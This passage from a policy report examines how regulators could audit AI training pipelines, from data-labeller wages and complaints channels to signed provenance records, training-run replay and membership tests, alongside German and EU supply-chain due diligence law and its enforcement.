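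Psychological harm leaves few traces that an auditor can inspect. Logs can show how long each person spent on violent material and whether shifts exceeded the daily limit. The auditor can also use them to help test a vendor's promise that people may refuse such tasks without penalty, by comparing how much work people received in the month before a refusal and the month after. To find out whether the counselling is any good, the auditor needs to ask the workers, and preferably also a clinician who doesn't report to the vendor.

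### How many people and records to check

An auditor can't interview all 6,000 data workers in the worked example and has to rely on a sample. Suppose that 5% of them earn less than the law requires, and that the auditor interviews n people at random. The probability of finding at least one underpaid worker is

1 − 0.95^n

which reaches 95% when n is 59. The size of the workforce hardly matters: 59 interviews would do about as well for 600,000 people.

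The formula assumes that everyone answers honestly. If fear keeps half of the underpaid workers quiet, the auditor needs 119 interviews for the same 95%. If it silences four out of five, the number rises to 299. An auditor who gains workers' trust can therefore learn as much from 59 interviews as a less trusted one learns from 299.

The formula also assumes that the list is complete. Before the developer discovered the undeclared subcontractor, its list had 5,650 of the 6,000 workers and omitted the subcontractor's 350. If all 300 underpaid workers (five per cent of 6,000) were employed there, neither a random sample of 59 from the list nor interviews with everyone on it would reach any of them. The auditor should therefore check the list against invoices and accounts before sampling from it.

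Auditors who travel can also miss a violation because they visit only some of the subcontractors. If one of the ten declared subcontractors underpays its staff and the auditor visits three at random, the chance of visiting that one is 30%, however many people the auditor talks to at each. Remote interviews make it practical to speak to a few people at all ten.

Similar arithmetic applies to records. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Had 1% of the records been wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would have been

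0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

If an auditor checks n randomly chosen records and finds no faults, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of faulty records at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean records the limit is one per cent, which can still be a lot of records in a large dataset. Sampling is therefore better at finding widespread carelessness than a few poisoned documents.

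When a sample does contain errors, a small one gives only a rough estimate of the error rate in the full dataset. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a check of 40 synthetic answers from a model's training data. Eleven of them (27.5%) contained clearly false claims, which was enough to show that the dataset had a serious problem, but the 95% interval ran from 16% to 43%. A single AI model did the checking and nobody confirmed its verdicts by hand, so the figure could also be wrong in either direction.

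An audit report that finds no problems should state how much checking the auditor did. Claeson explains that accountants distinguish "limited assurance", where the auditor has seen nothing to suggest that a statement is misleading, from "reasonable assurance", where the auditor has gathered positive evidence that it is right. A reader who sees only a certificate can't tell which kind of assurance it represents.

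### Signed records and bills of materials

The simplest technical safeguard is a signed provenance record. In the worked example, it could work like this:

1. Vendor D finishes a batch of captions and calculates a hash, or identifying code, for the file.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the date, the subcontractor's name and the number of people who did the work.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that Vendor D signed it and that nobody has changed it since.
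4. It sends a copy to an outside body, such as the regulator, so that nobody can backdate the record later.
5. The developer recalculates the hash when it receives the batch and again when a training run loads it.

If the hashes match, an auditor can conclude that the developer loaded the same file the vendor delivered, because two different files are extremely unlikely to share a modern hash by accident. The second step is weaker. Vendor D could have signed a record that left out its subcontractor, and every later check would still have passed, because those checks only test whether someone changed the record after it was signed.

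A developer can commit to a dataset without revealing it. It hashes each document, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single code, the root, remains. Once the root is public, the developer can't secretly swap a document, because the root would change. To prove that a particular page is in a dataset of 155 million documents, the developer needs to supply only the page and 28 other hashes. If it sorts the hashes before combining them, it can also prove that a page is missing by showing the two neighbouring hashes that the page's hash would fall between. But changing a single comma gives a page a new hash, so this proves only that the exact version is absent.

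A bill of materials is a list of components. Software companies use these lists to quickly find which of their products contain a faulty library. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats, now have fields for models and datasets. An AI bill of materials would name the starting model, each dataset and its version, the licences and the software, ideally with a hash for each. After the LiteLLM attack, a vendor with a complete list could have searched it for LiteLLM. But whoever writes the list may omit components, so an auditor has to compare it with invoices, storage systems and the code that launched the training run.

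### Replaying and proving a training run

Hashes and lists describe the files a developer says it used, but a developer could log one dataset and train on another. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to connect the data to the finished parameters. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud called this task "proof-of-training-data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

One way to check training records is to repeat parts of the training run. *OVIG* (2026) describes an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning, in which the developer saves the model's state at intervals and records which batches of data it used between them. An auditor picks an interval, loads the saved state, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next saved state. If the developer used different data from what it recorded, the results should differ.

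Repeating an honest training run can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The auditor has to allow for some discrepancy, but not enough to hide cheating. *OVIG* compares gradients, the calculated directions in which the parameters should move, and determines by experiment how much variation is harmless. It also saves work through "optimistic" auditing, which generally means accepting a result unless a check or a challenge exposes a problem.

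Replaying a whole training run would cost as much as training the model again. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and cost $100 million. Replaying 100 intervals at random would cost about $1 million. If the developer falsified 50 intervals, the auditor would have a 39% chance of catching at least one, and would need to replay about 600 to reach 95%. If the developer hid a small set of examples in a single interval, replaying 100 would catch it only 1% of the time. The auditor would do better to choose some intervals deliberately, such as those near the end of fine-tuning, where a small dataset can have a large effect.

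Choi and colleagues suggested a check that takes less compute because it doesn't require retraining. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. If the records list a batch right before a saved state, the model in that state should predict the batch unusually well, and an auditor can test this.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) uses random checks of the calculations themselves and traces the idea to work by Freivalds in 1979. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check whether C really is the product of A and B, a verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares

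A(Br) with Cr

This takes far less work than repeating the whole multiplication. If C is wrong, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so k independent comparisons miss it with probability at most (1/2)^k. Ten comparisons bring that below one in a thousand.

*Training Witnesses* also aims to prove that a developer did not use certain data, whereas statistical tests can usually show only that it did. Evidence of non-use would help an author who had opted out, or a developer falsely accused of training on a pirated book.

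Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest guarantee. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning. For each run, the developer publishes the dataset's root, a hash of the starting model, a hash of the file that describes the run, and a proof linking them to the finished model. For some parts of the run, it also publishes the random seed that determined which examples the model saw, so outsiders can check the selection. For the private parts, outsiders can check only a statement that the run respected its quotas.

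*Training Witnesses* notes that some of these methods work only for tiny models, and *OVIG* describes current proof systems as resource-intensive and difficult to deploy at scale for routine training of large models. A law passed now could therefore require hashes and saved states from frontier developers, but not a cryptographic proof of the whole run. Keeping the saved states would let auditors apply better methods later.

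Even a perfect proof would cover only the data and the calculations. It could show that the developer trained on the captions in Vendor D's file, but not who wrote them or how much the writers were paid.

### Testing a finished model

An author or regulator without access to the training records can only test the model. Most tests of whether a developer used a given text rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on. The tester measures how well the model predicts a passage and compares the result with the model's scores on similar passages it can't have seen.

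Membership inference tests work badly for single documents. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tried several versions on language models with up to 12 billion parameters, and in most settings they barely outperformed guessing. Detection was hard because the models had seen each document only once or a few times and because much text resembles other text. Some earlier successes came from comparing old documents with newer ones, so the test detected the documents' age rather than whether the model had trained on them.

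Larger collections are easier to detect because weak signals add up. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini and colleagues combined several such measurements over many documents. In their experiments, this distinguished the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on from the parts it had not, with no false positives. The method suits a newspaper with a large archive better than an illustrator with a few drawings. It also requires comparable text that the model has definitely not seen, which a publisher may have in unpublished drafts but a blogger may not.

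Owners can mark their data in advance. *OVIG* lists watermarks and "radioactive data", which leave a trace that the owner can later look for in the model. Marking doesn't help with data that a developer collected before the owner marked it.

Regulators may also want to know whether one model derives from another. Developers start training from random parameters, so two models trained from separate starts have unrelated parameters, while a fine-tuned copy keeps traces of the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) uses this fact to test whether two models are related. The tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 downloadable models, and they still worked after long fine-tuning. Another version works even when someone has tried to disguise a copy, but it gives no exact error rate.

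These tests would miss a model that a developer trained from its own random starting weights on another model's outputs. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) addresses this case for image generators. The generator's owner trains a model on the generator's pictures and checks whether a suspect model performs similarly enough to that model to have had the same source. In most comparisons, each with 64 suspect models, the test made no mistakes, but in one it wrongly flagged 4 of 64 models trained on real pictures.

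That is an error rate of about 6%, which could matter a great deal if the test were widely used. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 100 trained on a generator's pictures. At that rate, even a test that caught all 100 would also wrongly flag about 56 of the other 900, so more than a third of the flagged models would be false positives. A positive result would therefore justify demanding records, but it would not be enough on its own to justify a fine.

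| Method | Access needed | Known error rate | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records and hashes | Records and, to recalculate the hashes, the files | Negligible for altered files; unknown for false statements | Whether the signer told the truth |
| Bill of materials | The list, invoices and storage systems | Unknown | Components that the developer left out |
| Training replay | Data, code, saved states and similar chips | Depends on how much of the run the auditor repeats | Who produced the data |
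| Cryptographic proof | Published hashes and proof | Negligible by design | Who produced the data, and on what terms |
| Test for use of a dataset | The model's probabilities and comparable unseen text | Close to guessing for one document; much lower for large collections | That the developer did not use a document |
| Test for a shared origin | Both models' parameters | No related pair missed among 210 pairs | Training on another model's outputs |

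### Who could do the auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving private auditors deep access to developers' confidential information, and defines four levels of assurance. The table shows what auditors at each level would learn about training. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after.

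| Level | Evidence about training | Cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's own statements about its training processes | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Some of the training data, samples of logs, records of computing use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | All training data, detailed logs and proof of training | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
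| 4, very high | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The first is too weak for training records because auditors at that level largely trust a company's statements, so they would probably have accepted a list of ten subcontractors. At the second level, they would compare documents with practice but could still miss a training run that the developer never mentioned. Cost is hardly an objection, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year.

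The proposal concentrates on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, and doesn't cover labour. Experts who test models for dangerous capabilities have no particular skill in checking Kenyan payslips, and factory inspectors would struggle to interpret training logs. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, which could bring both kinds of expertise into one audit. Given what happened at Ali Enterprises, it would be wise to hold the lead auditor responsible for the subcontractors' work.

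Qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI safety have only a few hundred people working on it full-time. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. It also calls for waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors, and for limits on how much of an auditor's revenue can come from a single client. Auditors in other fields often use a limit of 10% or 15%, but this may be impractical with so few AI developers.

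Brundage and colleagues also worry about developers paying their auditors directly, and mention insurers, industry-wide levies and funds run by regulators as alternatives. They do not choose among these options, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as is usual. Gujarat's old system also had certified auditors and penalties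 for cheating, yet more than a quarter of the readings there were false passes.

Supporters of private auditing have more faith in reputation as a check on auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. That collapse should frighten other auditors, but the risk to its own reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's books.

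The Illinois audit would also reveal little about training data or vendors, because it covers the developer's procedures for catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Auditors get access to whatever is reasonably necessary, but the developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. These restrictions would suit an audit of a secret data mixture. Both the published report and the copies sent to the state may contain redactions. A due diligence regulator would need the full version to compare Vendor D's hours with its payroll.

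Developers may want auditors to write as little as possible. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive nevertheless endorsed a plan to make independent audits compulsory.

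California has started with two new laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations and takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering AI audits. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to a CalMatters summary.

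BSA, a trade group for software companies, objects that California is designating auditors before deciding what an audit should evaluate. The objection is reasonable for audits of model safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. The objection is weaker for audits of vendors and training records, because a legislature can tell auditors to compare payrolls with bank transfers, hashes with stored files, and subcontractor lists with invoices. Two competent auditors who made these comparisons should reach much the same answer.

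## Providing complaints, remedy and enforcement

Suppose an audit finds that Vendor D's undeclared subcontractor pays its 350 captioners $2 an hour, although Vendor D's contract with the developer guarantees them $3. They each worked 160 hours in June, or 56,000 hours in total, so they were underpaid by $56,000 that month. A frontier developer could easily pay that sum, but it is harder to make sure that the money reaches the workers and that the subcontractor doesn't underpay them again in July.

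### Correcting the terms of the work

Under the UN Guiding Principles, the developer should help pay the arrears if the price it paid was too low to cover $3 an hour, and then raise that price. Otherwise Vendor D and the subcontractor should pay, and the developer should use its leverage to make them. The CSDDD may require a company to change its own purchasing practices.

Partnership on AI has written guidelines for companies that buy data work, and reports that the OECD has incorporated them into its guidance for AI. Under the guidelines, a buyer should pay workers more than the local living wage, run a pilot before the main project, choose people suited to the task, check the instructions, and communicate regularly with the workers. The pilot is especially useful when a vendor pays by the task, because setting a fair rate requires knowing how long the task takes.

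The worker in the earlier audit example spent three and a half hours earning ten cents for each of 50 accepted answers. To earn $3 an hour, she would need

(3.5 × $3) / 50 = $0.21

for each accepted answer. If the vendor paid her separately for her hour and a half of waiting and testing, 12 cents would be enough.

Partnership on AI also observes that several teams within a company make decisions that affect data workers. For example, a research team might bring a deadline forward by two weeks after the purchasing department has fixed the price, and neither might realise that the vendor's staff will now work unpaid overtime. A law could require one named manager to approve the price, the deadline and the minimum pay together.

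A developer has the most leverage just before it signs or renews a contract. At that point it can insist on access to payrolls, a date by which the vendor must pay any arrears, and the same terms for subcontractors. It should also agree on how the contract will end, because a buyer's sudden exit can hurt workers, as it did at Sama and in eastern Congo's mines. Three months' pay at $3 an hour for all 800 of Vendor D's captioners would be about $1.15 million. If the developer deposited that amount with a third party at the start, the workers could collect it even if Vendor D went bankrupt.

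Money is a less complete remedy for psychological harm. A labeller may develop symptoms after a project has ended, when she no longer deals with the vendor or the developer. The developer could pay for treatment at an independent clinic for a fixed period after the work stops, and let former workers go there without the vendor's permission.

### Complaining under a secrecy agreement

The captioners know about the missing dollar long before an auditor does. Under the German Act, they could use a covered company's complaints procedure, even if they work for one of its indirect suppliers, or they could apply to BAFA. The CSDDD has similar channels. Affected people, unions and other representatives can complain to the company, which must keep a complainant's identity confidential and explain whether it considers the complaint justified. Complainants can ask to meet the company's representatives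 about severe harm. Anyone can also report a well-founded concern to a national supervisory authority.

A worker who labels descriptions of violence for one of Vendor C's subcontractors under a non-disclosure agreement probably doesn't know which developer is the customer. *Stellungnahme zum 16. Bericht der Bundesregierung über ihre Menschenrechtspolitik* (Pitz, 2026) describes the same obstacle in other industries. Pitz is a legal adviser at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supports people who bring such complaints. Even workers who identify a German buyer may find that its complaints website isn't in their language, and companies often tell them little about what happens after they complain.

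Pitz wants BAFA to publish a list of the companies the Act covers, and wants those companies to name their direct and indirect suppliers. The German federal government told opposition MPs that the Act does not provide for a list of covered companies (Bundesregierung, 2025). A right to ask whether a developer uses a particular subcontractor, as in the one-page disclosure, would solve this part of the labeller's problem without a full public list.

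To file as an applicant, the labeller must also tell BAFA who she is, according to the same answer, though BAFA can black out parts of the file if there are grounds to do so. The MPs described a case from April 2025 in which BAFA rejected a complaint from five Palestinians about alleged land theft because they had not submitted powers of attorney signed in their own names. An anonymous tip is safer, but it does not give the sender a right to take part in the proceedings. Pitz recommends letting people complain anonymously without losing that right. A union could also check the labeller's identity and vouch for her to the authority.

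She could report her pay, hours and daily number of violent passages without describing the customer's project, but if her non-disclosure agreement is broadly worded, it might cover those facts too. The CSDDD extends the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of due diligence law. Those rules protect contractors and suppliers' workers, and a secrecy clause cannot remove that protection. But a court in Nairobi doesn't have to apply them. The developer could give her more practical protection by requiring every vendor and subcontractor to release workers from secrecy, in writing, for complaints about their working conditions.

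None of the CSDDD's channels will be compulsory before July 2029. Until then, people who label data for Google or Microsoft have a route under the German Act, which Johnston found covers both companies, but people who work on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models have no direct route under it. They could try one of the national contact points that governments run under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Germany's contact point offers to mediate complaints about particular cases, according to its annual report to parliament (Bundesregierung (2026)).

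One case involved similar work at Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that runs call centres and moderates online content. In 2019 the legal group Sherpa and UNI Global Union, an international union federation, sent the company a formal notice under the vigilance law over workers' rights at its foreign sites. The following year, UNI and French unions complained to France's contact point about Covid safety. The contact point recommended stronger due diligence but had no power to order it. Teleperformance and UNI signed a global agreement in December 2022, but this followed several years of campaigning, so the complaint was probably not the only cause.

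### BAFA's inspections and fines

In 2024 BAFA carried out 851 inspections on its own initiative, received 290 complaints, and judged that most of the inspected companies were meeting their duties well or very well. Green party MPs cited these figures in questions to the German government (Bundesregierung). Its July 2026 answer, *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), provides most of the later figures in the table. The staff number for 2024 comes from the government's answer of October 2025.

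| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on the Act | 97 (April 2024) | 40 (mid-2026) |
| New risk-based inspections | 308 (2025) | None listed (January to May 2026) |
| Inspections completed per month | 43 (January to September 2025) | 41 (October 2025 to May 2026) |
| Fine proceedings closed | 11 (January to September 2025) | 3 (October 2025 to May 2026) |

The number of completed inspections barely changed because BAFA was working through old cases, so it did not reflect the decline in new inspections. BAFA had expected to carry out about 1,100 risk-based inspections in 2025, and by July 2026 the economics ministry had still not settled the inspection plan for that year. Between January and May, BAFA opened only 13 inspections of its own, all in response to specific information.

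BAFA received 137 applications between 1 January and 25 June 2026, close to the 2024 rate if BAFA counts applications and complaints in the same way. It opened inspections on 85 of them and completed three. It advised the company in one case, rejected another as unfounded and discontinued the third. A labeller who urgently needs her missing wages could not rely on this procedure.

BAFA can close a proceeding without imposing a fine, so the figures for fines are easy to misread. Of the 164 risk-based inspections that BAFA completed in the first five months of 2026, 103 ended with official advice, and BAFA found a violation in only 14. These inspections focused mainly on risk analyses and policy statements, so a good result shows that a company has a sound process on paper but gives little information about what its suppliers' workers earn.

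In June 2026, 43 people from BAFA's supply-chain department were doing other work, including 19 handling subsidies for electric cars. ZDFheute's *Reiche und die Lieferketten* quotes an internal letter in which the economics ministry welcomed such transfers, and reports that two people were running all eight of the department's units. BAFA had also stopped developing a database of supply-chain risks. Its guidance on how companies should provide remedy, due in December 2025, still had no publication date in July. The government says that BAFA is fulfilling its legal duties in full.

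Part of the slowdown was deliberate. In September 2025, the economics ministry limited BAFA to serious violations and, with the labour ministry's agreement, stopped its review of company reports. *Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, a notice from the German chamber of public accountants (WPK), says the ministry told BAFA to act with restraint and in a "business-friendly manner". BAFA also had to drop proceedings over offences that a pending bill would abolish. The government said it wanted to avoid legal uncertainty while parliament considered the changes. Pitz argues that the instruction violated the Act and the separation of powers.

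Whether or not a court would accept that argument, a ministry suspended much of a law with a letter. The CSDDD requires supervisory authorities to be legally and functionally independent, which should make such instructions harder to give. A law on AI training could go further by setting a minimum number of inspections per year, reserving staff for them, and requiring the regulator to publish the progress of every complaint without naming the complainant.

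### The bill to weaken the German Act

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025) would abolish the duty to publish an annual report, retroactive to January 2023. It would also cut nine of the Act's thirteen offences. BAFA could still fine companies for failing to prevent or remedy human rights violations, to draw up or carry out a plan to end them, or to set up a complaints procedure. The basic maximum fine would be €800,000, which German law multiplies by ten for companies. For some failures to remedy a violation, the maximum for the largest companies would still depend on their turnover.

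Companies would still have to analyse risks and keep records, but BAFA could no longer fine them for failing to do so. For training pipelines, this would remove the penalty where it is most needed, because a developer that never asks Vendor D about subcontractors doesn't learn about the 350 captioners. A regulator would then have to discover the underpayment by other means before it could punish the developer for failing to correct it.

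The government estimates that ending the reports would save companies about €4.1 million a year in total. That is roughly €800 for each of the approximately 5,200 companies the Act covers. Business associations seem right to say in the open letter *Nationalen Sonderweg beenden* (2026) that the bill offers no noticeable relief, since the due diligence duties and detailed record-keeping would remain. The small saving also weakens the case for abolishing the reports, which give outsiders at least some information about what companies do. According to the bill, BAFA's staffing needs would hardly change, so the bill doesn't justify moving half the department to other work.

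The National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that advises the government on red tape, wanted the bill to go further and adopt the EU directive's scope, arguing that stricter national rules put German companies at a disadvantage. The coalition has since agreed to adopt that scope, which van Rinsum summarised as a law for 150 companies. That is an official estimate of how many companies headquartered in Germany would meet the EU's higher thresholds. Comparing it with 5,200 exaggerates the cut somewhat, because about 3,000 of those are foreign companies with a branch in Germany. But the law would still stop covering more than nine in ten of the other 2,200.

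Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, a coalition that campaigns for the Act, says in its briefing *Argumentationshilfe Lieferkettengesetz* (2025) that some of the companies a narrower scope would release already face complaints. It considers narrowing the scope probably unlawful because this would lower the existing level of human rights protection. In a legal memorandum for the coalition, *Implementation of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive under the Omnibus I*, Grabosch (2026) agrees that international and European law limit how far Germany can weaken the Act. He also sees a considerable chance that Omnibus I is partly unlawful and that a court could declare it void. The government maintains that its bill complies with EU and international law, and companies can't safely plan on either outcome.

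Parliament held a first reading of the bill in January 2026, and the coalition later aimed to put the EU rules into German law in the autumn. In December, *Lieferkettengesetz* (Koch, 2026) reported that the government was still working on weakening the Act. Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam were asking for it to be strengthened, including with a right to damages that would make it easier for foreign workers to sue in Germany.

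### What French courts can order

In France, courts handle the enforcement that Germany assigns to BAFA. In December 2023, a Paris court made the first ruling on the contents of a vigilance plan. The union SUD PTT had sued the postal company La Poste over concerns about undocumented workers at subcontractors that handled parcels. The court found the company's risk map too general to show which risks needed attention first. It ordered La Poste to rank its risks, use that ranking to assess subcontractors, set up a warning system after consulting the unions, and publish a way of monitoring whether its measures worked.

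By that standard, a developer would have to distinguish the 300 people who label violent text from those who caption ordinary pictures, and show that it checks their employers accordingly. Listing "working conditions at suppliers" as a risk would not be enough. But the judges refused to impose the specific measures the union wanted, because the law leaves that choice to the company. A French court could therefore find a developer's plan for protecting labellers inadequate, but it probably wouldn't limit their work on violent material to two hours a day.

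A union doesn't need a regulator's permission to bring such a case, so a ministry can't stop it by reassigning the regulator's staff to work on electric cars. But the union has to find the money and evidence itself. A rule that allows both regulatory enforcement and union cases would give workers another option if one fails.

### Fines and damages under the CSDDD

The 2024 version of the CSDDD required member states to allow fines of at least 5% of a company's worldwide turnover in the most serious cases. Omnibus I replaced this with a ceiling of 3%. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. That is more than enough to make a developer take a $56,000 wage claim seriously, if it expects the authority to impose such a fine. BAFA's record suggests that the number of inspections deserves as much thought as the maximum fine.

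Fines go to the state and do not compensate anyone. Supervisory authorities under the CSDDD can also order a company to provide remedy, which would be more useful to the captioners. If the authority doesn't act, the captioners would have to sue, and Omnibus I has made that harder by removing the EU-wide rules on liability. Each member state can decide whether a breach of due diligence gives victims a claim. Where a state allows a claim, victims are entitled to full compensation.

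Each of the 350 captioners lost $160 in June, too little to justify hiring a European lawyer individually. The 2024 directive would have required member states to let unions and charities bring claims on victims' behalf, and to apply its liability rules even when another country's law would normally govern the case. The directive no longer contains either requirement. A European court might therefore apply Kenyan law to an injury in Kenya, and the workers might have to prove how decisions inside a developer in San Francisco affected their wages.

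Pitz recommends that Germany restore the second of these protections and reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show it took proper care. This would suit AI training well, because the developer holds the contracts, invoices and deadlines that would settle most disputes. It would also give developers a reason to keep good records. Developers might face claims over subcontractors they had no realistic way of discovering, so a law could let them defend themselves with evidence of the checks they made, such as comparing Vendor D's hours with its list of workers.

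### Company conduct and workers' conditions

BAFA's 2024 inspections and Norway's evaluation of its own Act provide reasonably good evidence that due diligence laws change companies. Companies also seem to find the duties tolerable. *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)?* (2025), a summary from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), cites a survey in which only 8% of companies saw a need to reduce them. But a company can hire a human rights officer, rewrite its supplier code and analyse its risks every year without raising anyone's wages.

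The evidence about workers is mainly individual cases. *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (Schufft, 2026), written for the campaign groups Germanwatch and Misereor, collects examples, drawing on 21 interviews with people from unions, companies, associations and charities. The examples about lorry drivers are the most relevant to data work. Haulage companies often hide behind several layers of subcontractors, as some labelling vendors do, and the drivers rarely have a contract with the company whose goods they carry.

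One driver had gone without pay for four months. A haulage company refused to pay him even after a German union confederation intervened, but paid promptly once he complained to the customers that the Act covered. A Georgian driver received back pay after an adviser involved a large chain of DIY shops. An adviser at Faire Mobilität, a union-backed service for mobile workers, told Schufft that companies now take complaints much more seriously than before, and that some try to protect themselves with ineffective compliance reports.

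In Türkiye, a German retailer had gone to court to stop a union from gaining official recognition, but it agreed to negotiate after unions threatened legal action under the German Act. The resulting agreement substantially raised pay for nearly 1,000 employees. Banana workers' unions in Ecuador and Costa Rica complained to four German supermarket chains, with more mixed results. One supplier paid missing wages and another stopped using labour brokers, but two of the chains refused to develop effective measures with the workers. In Bangladesh, a complaint to BAFA led to isolated improvements in wage payments and reductions in overtime, but neither the companies nor BAFA involved the union that had complained.

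Schufft's cases show that the Act can help workers to get paid, but not how often it does. The publishers campaign for the Act and had good reason to look for successes. The drivers and union members also used strikes, publicity and other pressure. Schufft acknowledges that few scientific studies exist so far and that the violations a law prevents are hard to count. Pitz, who also supports the Act, calls the successes exceptions. Brot für die Welt's *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, co-published by ECCHR, likewise found hardly any effective remedy in BAFA's complaints procedure.

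The political argument over the Act has probably affected its results too. Schufft's interviewees agreed that years of debate about weakening it had slowed companies down, and some companies had already cut jobs or paused supply-chain measures because they expected the rules to change. A disappointing record may therefore partly reflect weak enforcement and uncertainty about the law's future, not only the due diligence model. A new AI law could easily suffer from the same uncertainty.

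Lawmakers could get better evidence about data work than they have about banana farming or road haulage, because labelling platforms already record hours and payments. To find out whether inspections raise pay, a regulator could inspect vendors in random order and, after a year or two, compare hourly pay at those it had inspected with pay at those it hadn't yet reached. It would also need to interview workers about unpaid time and check that vendors weren't moving people to subcontractors outside the records.

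## Choosing the legal instrument

Lawmakers who want a developer to find Vendor D's undeclared subcontractor can regulate the developer as a company, regulate the model it sells, or have public buyers demand proper records. The EU could issue guidance under the CSDDD, change the directive's thresholds, add questions about labour to the documentation the AI Act requires, or write a product regulation like its batteries regulation. Public buyers and US states could also act without waiting for the EU or Congress.

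### Guidance on the existing directive

According to DLA Piper (2026), the CSDDD requires the Commission to publish general due diligence guidelines by 26 July 2027. The Commission could therefore add a chapter on training data without a vote in Parliament, though writing it would take some officials' time.

Such a chapter could clarify points that the directive leaves open for AI. It could confirm that crawling is part of a developer's own operations and that "safe and healthy working conditions" include protection from psychological injury. It could also explain whether contractors count toward a vendor's size when a supervisor decides if the vendor is small enough to be protected from questions. The 2024 text also asked the Commission for model contract clauses. In AI, these could require vendors to name their subcontractors and could release workers from secrecy obligations when they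 complain about their conditions.

Guidance can't extend the directive to Mistral or add a right to the directive's annex, and courts don't have to follow guidance. But a developer's lawyers would usually rather follow a published interpretation than defend their own.

### New thresholds through the review clause

The Commission must review the directive by 26 July 2031 and every five years after that (Clifford Chance, *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms*, 2026). The review covers the size thresholds, so it is the obvious occasion to add a test that suits AI. But the Commission proposed the original directive in February 2022, and companies do not have to comply until July 2029. At that pace, an amendment proposed in early 2032 would take effect in 2039, or in 2037 without the two years of postponements.

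A later majority can also delete a review clause. The 2024 directive had one that envisaged extending due diligence duties to financial services, and Omnibus I removed it, according to CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*. But the Commission can propose an amendment at any time, and it proposed Omnibus I only seven months after the directive entered into force.

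Johnston proposes replacing employee thresholds with a test of a company's presence in each market. A country's due diligence law would cover any foreign company with $10 million in revenue or more than 100,000 users there. He cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms according to how many people they reach, as evidence that such a test is politically feasible. But the Act's strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users across the EU. A fixed user threshold is also a different share of each country's population, since 100,000 people are about 0.1% of Germany's population but nearly 2% of Norway's.

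Johnston would at least lower the threshold in Germany's LkSG from 1,000 employees to 100 or 200. He would separate the scope of Norway's Transparency Act from tax law, so that the Act could cover developers that sell to Norwegians but have no office in Norway. He thinks countries still writing their national versions of the CSDDD should cover services as well as goods and drop any requirement of physical presence. They could also state that the law applies to AI companies, including their hardware and software. He would consider adding duties about harm from the use of AI, but warns that these might interfere with the AI Act.

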